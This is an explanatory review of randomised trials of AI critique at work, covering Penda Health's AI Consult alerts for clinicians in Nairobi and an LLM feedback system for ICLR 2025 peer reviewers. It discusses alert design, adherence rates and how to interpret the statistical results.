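Clinicians and peer reviewers have used AI critique at work on a large scale. In Kenya, a model checked clinicians' notes during patient visits. Reviewers for a machine-learning conference received a model's comments on reviews they had just written. Both projects included randomised trials, and the Kenyan one also measured patient outcomes. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of AI critique on practising lawyers' own drafts.

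### From critique on request to automatic checks

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer with about three years of medical training rather than a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinicians clicked a button and chose a type of feedback, and an OpenAI model commented on their notes.

In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians used the button in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although the monthly share rose from 4% to 47%. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. The researchers warn that overconfident people will underuse a tool that gives feedback only when asked. The lawyer with the hearsay brief has the same problem, because a lawyer who believes that counsel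 objected at trial has no reason to ask about it.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which the clinician had requested the fullest type of feedback. In 62% of them, the clinician made no change in response. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) the clinician adopted at least part of the harmful advice. The feedback reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in only 118 visits, about a fifth of the number whose original notes raised a safety concern. This share and the 58% are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that clinicians were no more likely to accept good advice than bad. Follow-up reviews found that the advice had harmed no patients. Clinicians' ratings did not help identify the problem, since 99.5% of those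 that Obong'o and colleagues counted were positive.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe in detail. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

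- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse.

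In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri said she thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She probably would not have clicked a button to request a check on what she thought was a cold.

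### Setting the alert threshold

During the 2025 study, AI Consult returned about 7.5 responses per visit, and the median visit lasted 16 minutes. If every response had been a pop-up, the clinician would have been interrupted about every two minutes.

Penda set the threshold for each alert colour through the model's instructions, using definitions and worked examples. Missing vital signs always had to trigger a red alert, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too much change in how the clinics worked, so Penda made the rule more lenient. Testing also exposed a loop in which closing one red alert prompted a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another.

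A critic that finds more errors can prevent fewer of them if it issues too many alerts, because clinicians decide whether to read an alert based on how useful the previous ones were. Suppose a strict threshold produces 100 alerts, 50 of them about serious errors, and clinicians read 80% of the alerts. They learn of 40 serious errors. If a looser threshold produces 700 alerts, 70 of them about serious errors, but clinicians read only 30%, they learn of 21.

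Korom and colleagues tested whether the colours were informative by comparing the last colour in each visit with independent physicians' judgments of the same record. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

| Last colour | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
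| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. Physicians still found treatment errors in a third of the visits that got a green tick. Some of the mismatch arose because the physicians agreed only modestly with each other about what counted as an error.

### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the model checked the notes without showing alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then graded a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

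After the first month, which Penda treated as a trial run, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The clinicians with the tool may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned to write notes that the model would not flag. The study did not take the tool away to see what happened, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

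Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, and OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians graded blind, which gives some protection against bias. They could judge only what the clinician had written down, which is a more serious weakness. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters compared with 490, and thorough notes can make care look better than it was.

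When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, the measured drop in treatment errors was 21.5%, compared with 13% when physicians graded them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had been writing notes for a model to check. Using a model judge to test other critics is likely to inflate the results in the same way.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

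### The randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*

A team led from the Kenya Medical Research Institute–Wellcome Trust Research Programme then tested whether the tool helped patients, and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded.

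The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm or an error such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers had the tool.

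Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, but the adjusted figure favours using it. This can happen when the two groups of patients are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The example below uses hypothetical figures for two clinics, one with patients who are more likely to get worse.

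| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. The adjusted figure is so the better guide, though it is too uncertain to establish a benefit. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds of failure, and the number of failures was higher with the tool.

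Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so many officers in the group without AI Consult had probably used it before and may have kept any good habits they learned from it.

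The records improved more clearly. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better plans may be the model's text. The trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether a patient with a fever received the right antibiotic or a patient with high blood pressure began treatment, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

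### Sound criticism that clinicians did not follow

Agweyu and colleagues also had the expert panel review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly), 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

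Bad alerts cannot explain why clinicians followed only 195 of the 1,000 alerts in full. The panel considered 918 of the alerts sound, so clinicians failed to follow at least 723 sound alerts in full. The panel also judged that 71.6% of clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Even if all 195 decisions to follow an alert in full were unjustified, at least 521 of the other 805 decisions were too.

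An alert can be safe and appropriate without being very useful, so the 91.8% figure is not quite the critic's precision. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are rarely wrong. One clinician in the 2025 study was frustrated to get red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others wanted advice that reflected Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. Some wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so even good advice came too late.

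Ignored alerts limit what a better model can achieve. Suppose a critic detects 60% of serious errors and clinicians correct 20% of those it reports. The critic then prevents 12% of serious errors. A critic that detected every serious error would raise this to 20%, but doubling the share that clinicians correct would raise it to 24% with the same model.

Penda's experience suggests that people can learn to respond to alerts more often. In the first month of the 2025 study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction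 in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the tool much faster during that first month. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts got worse again towards the end of the study. The randomised trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may partly explain why clinicians ignored so many alerts.

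Pressure to comply also has drawbacks. The model determines when an alert is resolved, so clinicians can improve their rate by rewording a note. They may also accept more bad advice, which users of the first version already followed too readily. Managers should do as Penda did and have experts check a sample of the alerts before pressing clinicians to follow them.

In one case from the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they were not yet displaying reliably. When users don't act on a model's criticism, the developer first has to find out whether they saw it.

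### Criticising reviewers' own reviews

Researchers who submit a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) receive reviews from about four other researchers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a trial at the 2025 conference that randomly selected half of the 44,831 reviews for criticism by a model. Reviewers received private comments about an hour after submitting a selected review, and could revise the review or ignore the comments.

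The system looked for three problems: vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several steps:

1. Two copies of the model each read the paper and the review and wrote comments.
2. A third copy merged the two lists.
3. A fourth checked the comments for accuracy and clarity and removed superficial ones and nitpicks, following examples in its instructions.
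4. A fifth put the remaining comments into a standard format.
5. Automatic tests checked, for instance, that each comment was constructive and did more than restate the review. If the comments failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing.

Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received comments, usually three or four. The system did not comment on 2,692 (12%) because they were already good enough, and the other 829 failed the tests.

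Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because the first figure leaves out reviews that needed no comments, while the control group includes them. If none of the selected reviewers who received no comments made an update, the rate for all selected reviews is 22.4%, so the comments raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points.

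As in Kenya, most of the advice had no visible effect. Thakkar and colleagues used a model to estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 comments, or about 18%. Reviewers who received fewer comments tended to adopt a larger share of them. Short lists may get more attention, but this result does not prove it, because the system also sent fewer comments on better reviews.

The evidence that the reviews improved is limited. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these from reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the comments. The result shows that reviews usually read better when reviewers took most of the advice, but not how much the average review improved.

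It also does not show that the reviewers' criticisms became more accurate. The system was not designed to find faults that reviewers had missed, and it seldom pointed out their misunderstandings, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Most of its comments asked reviewers for more detail, which can be cosmetic. One reviewer complained that a paper on image recognition covered too few tasks, then added two questions copied word for word from the system's comment. Another asked how a method performed on the Llama model. When the system pointed out that the paper already reported this for Llama 2, the reviewer made the request more specific by asking for results on Llama 3, instead of withdrawing it.

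Reviews in the selected group grew by 21 words on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and authors' replies were 6% longer. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real increase in the acceptance rate would not have shown that the decisions were better.

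These figures come from the 2025 preprint, and anyone who needs exact numbers should check them against the 2026 journal version. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a newer experiment at another machine-learning conference, also leaves open whether the benefits reviewers perceive lead to better reviews.

### Comparing the trials

| | Who started the critique | How it was filtered | Main outcome | Result |
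|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, first version | The clinician | Clinician chose the type of feedback | Changes to the notes | No change in 62% of visits |
| AI Consult, 2025 study | The system, during the visit | Three colours, with only red interrupting | Errors that physicians found in the record | 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | The system, during the visit | The same | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference |
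| ICLR 2025 | The system, an hour after submission | A model removed nitpicks, then automatic tests | Updates to reviews | 26.6% compared with 9.4% |

Critique that started automatically reached people who would not have asked for it, but it did not make them act on it. Clinicians fully followed about a fifth of red alerts, and reviewers adopted about a fifth of comments, although the two figures measure different things.

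The filters also handled less serious criticisms differently. Penda's system still delivered moderate criticisms but let clinicians decide whether to open them, which suits work where a missed problem can be dangerous. The ICLR system deleted minor criticisms before anyone saw them. That saves the reader more time, but nobody will notice if the filter removes something important. No trial directly compared different filters, or automatic critique with critique on request, so the table cannot show which design works best.

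The clearest effects were on the writing. Clinicians wrote notes that were rated higher, and reviewers wrote longer reviews. The effect on patients was uncertain, and nobody measured the effect on the quality of the conference's decisions.
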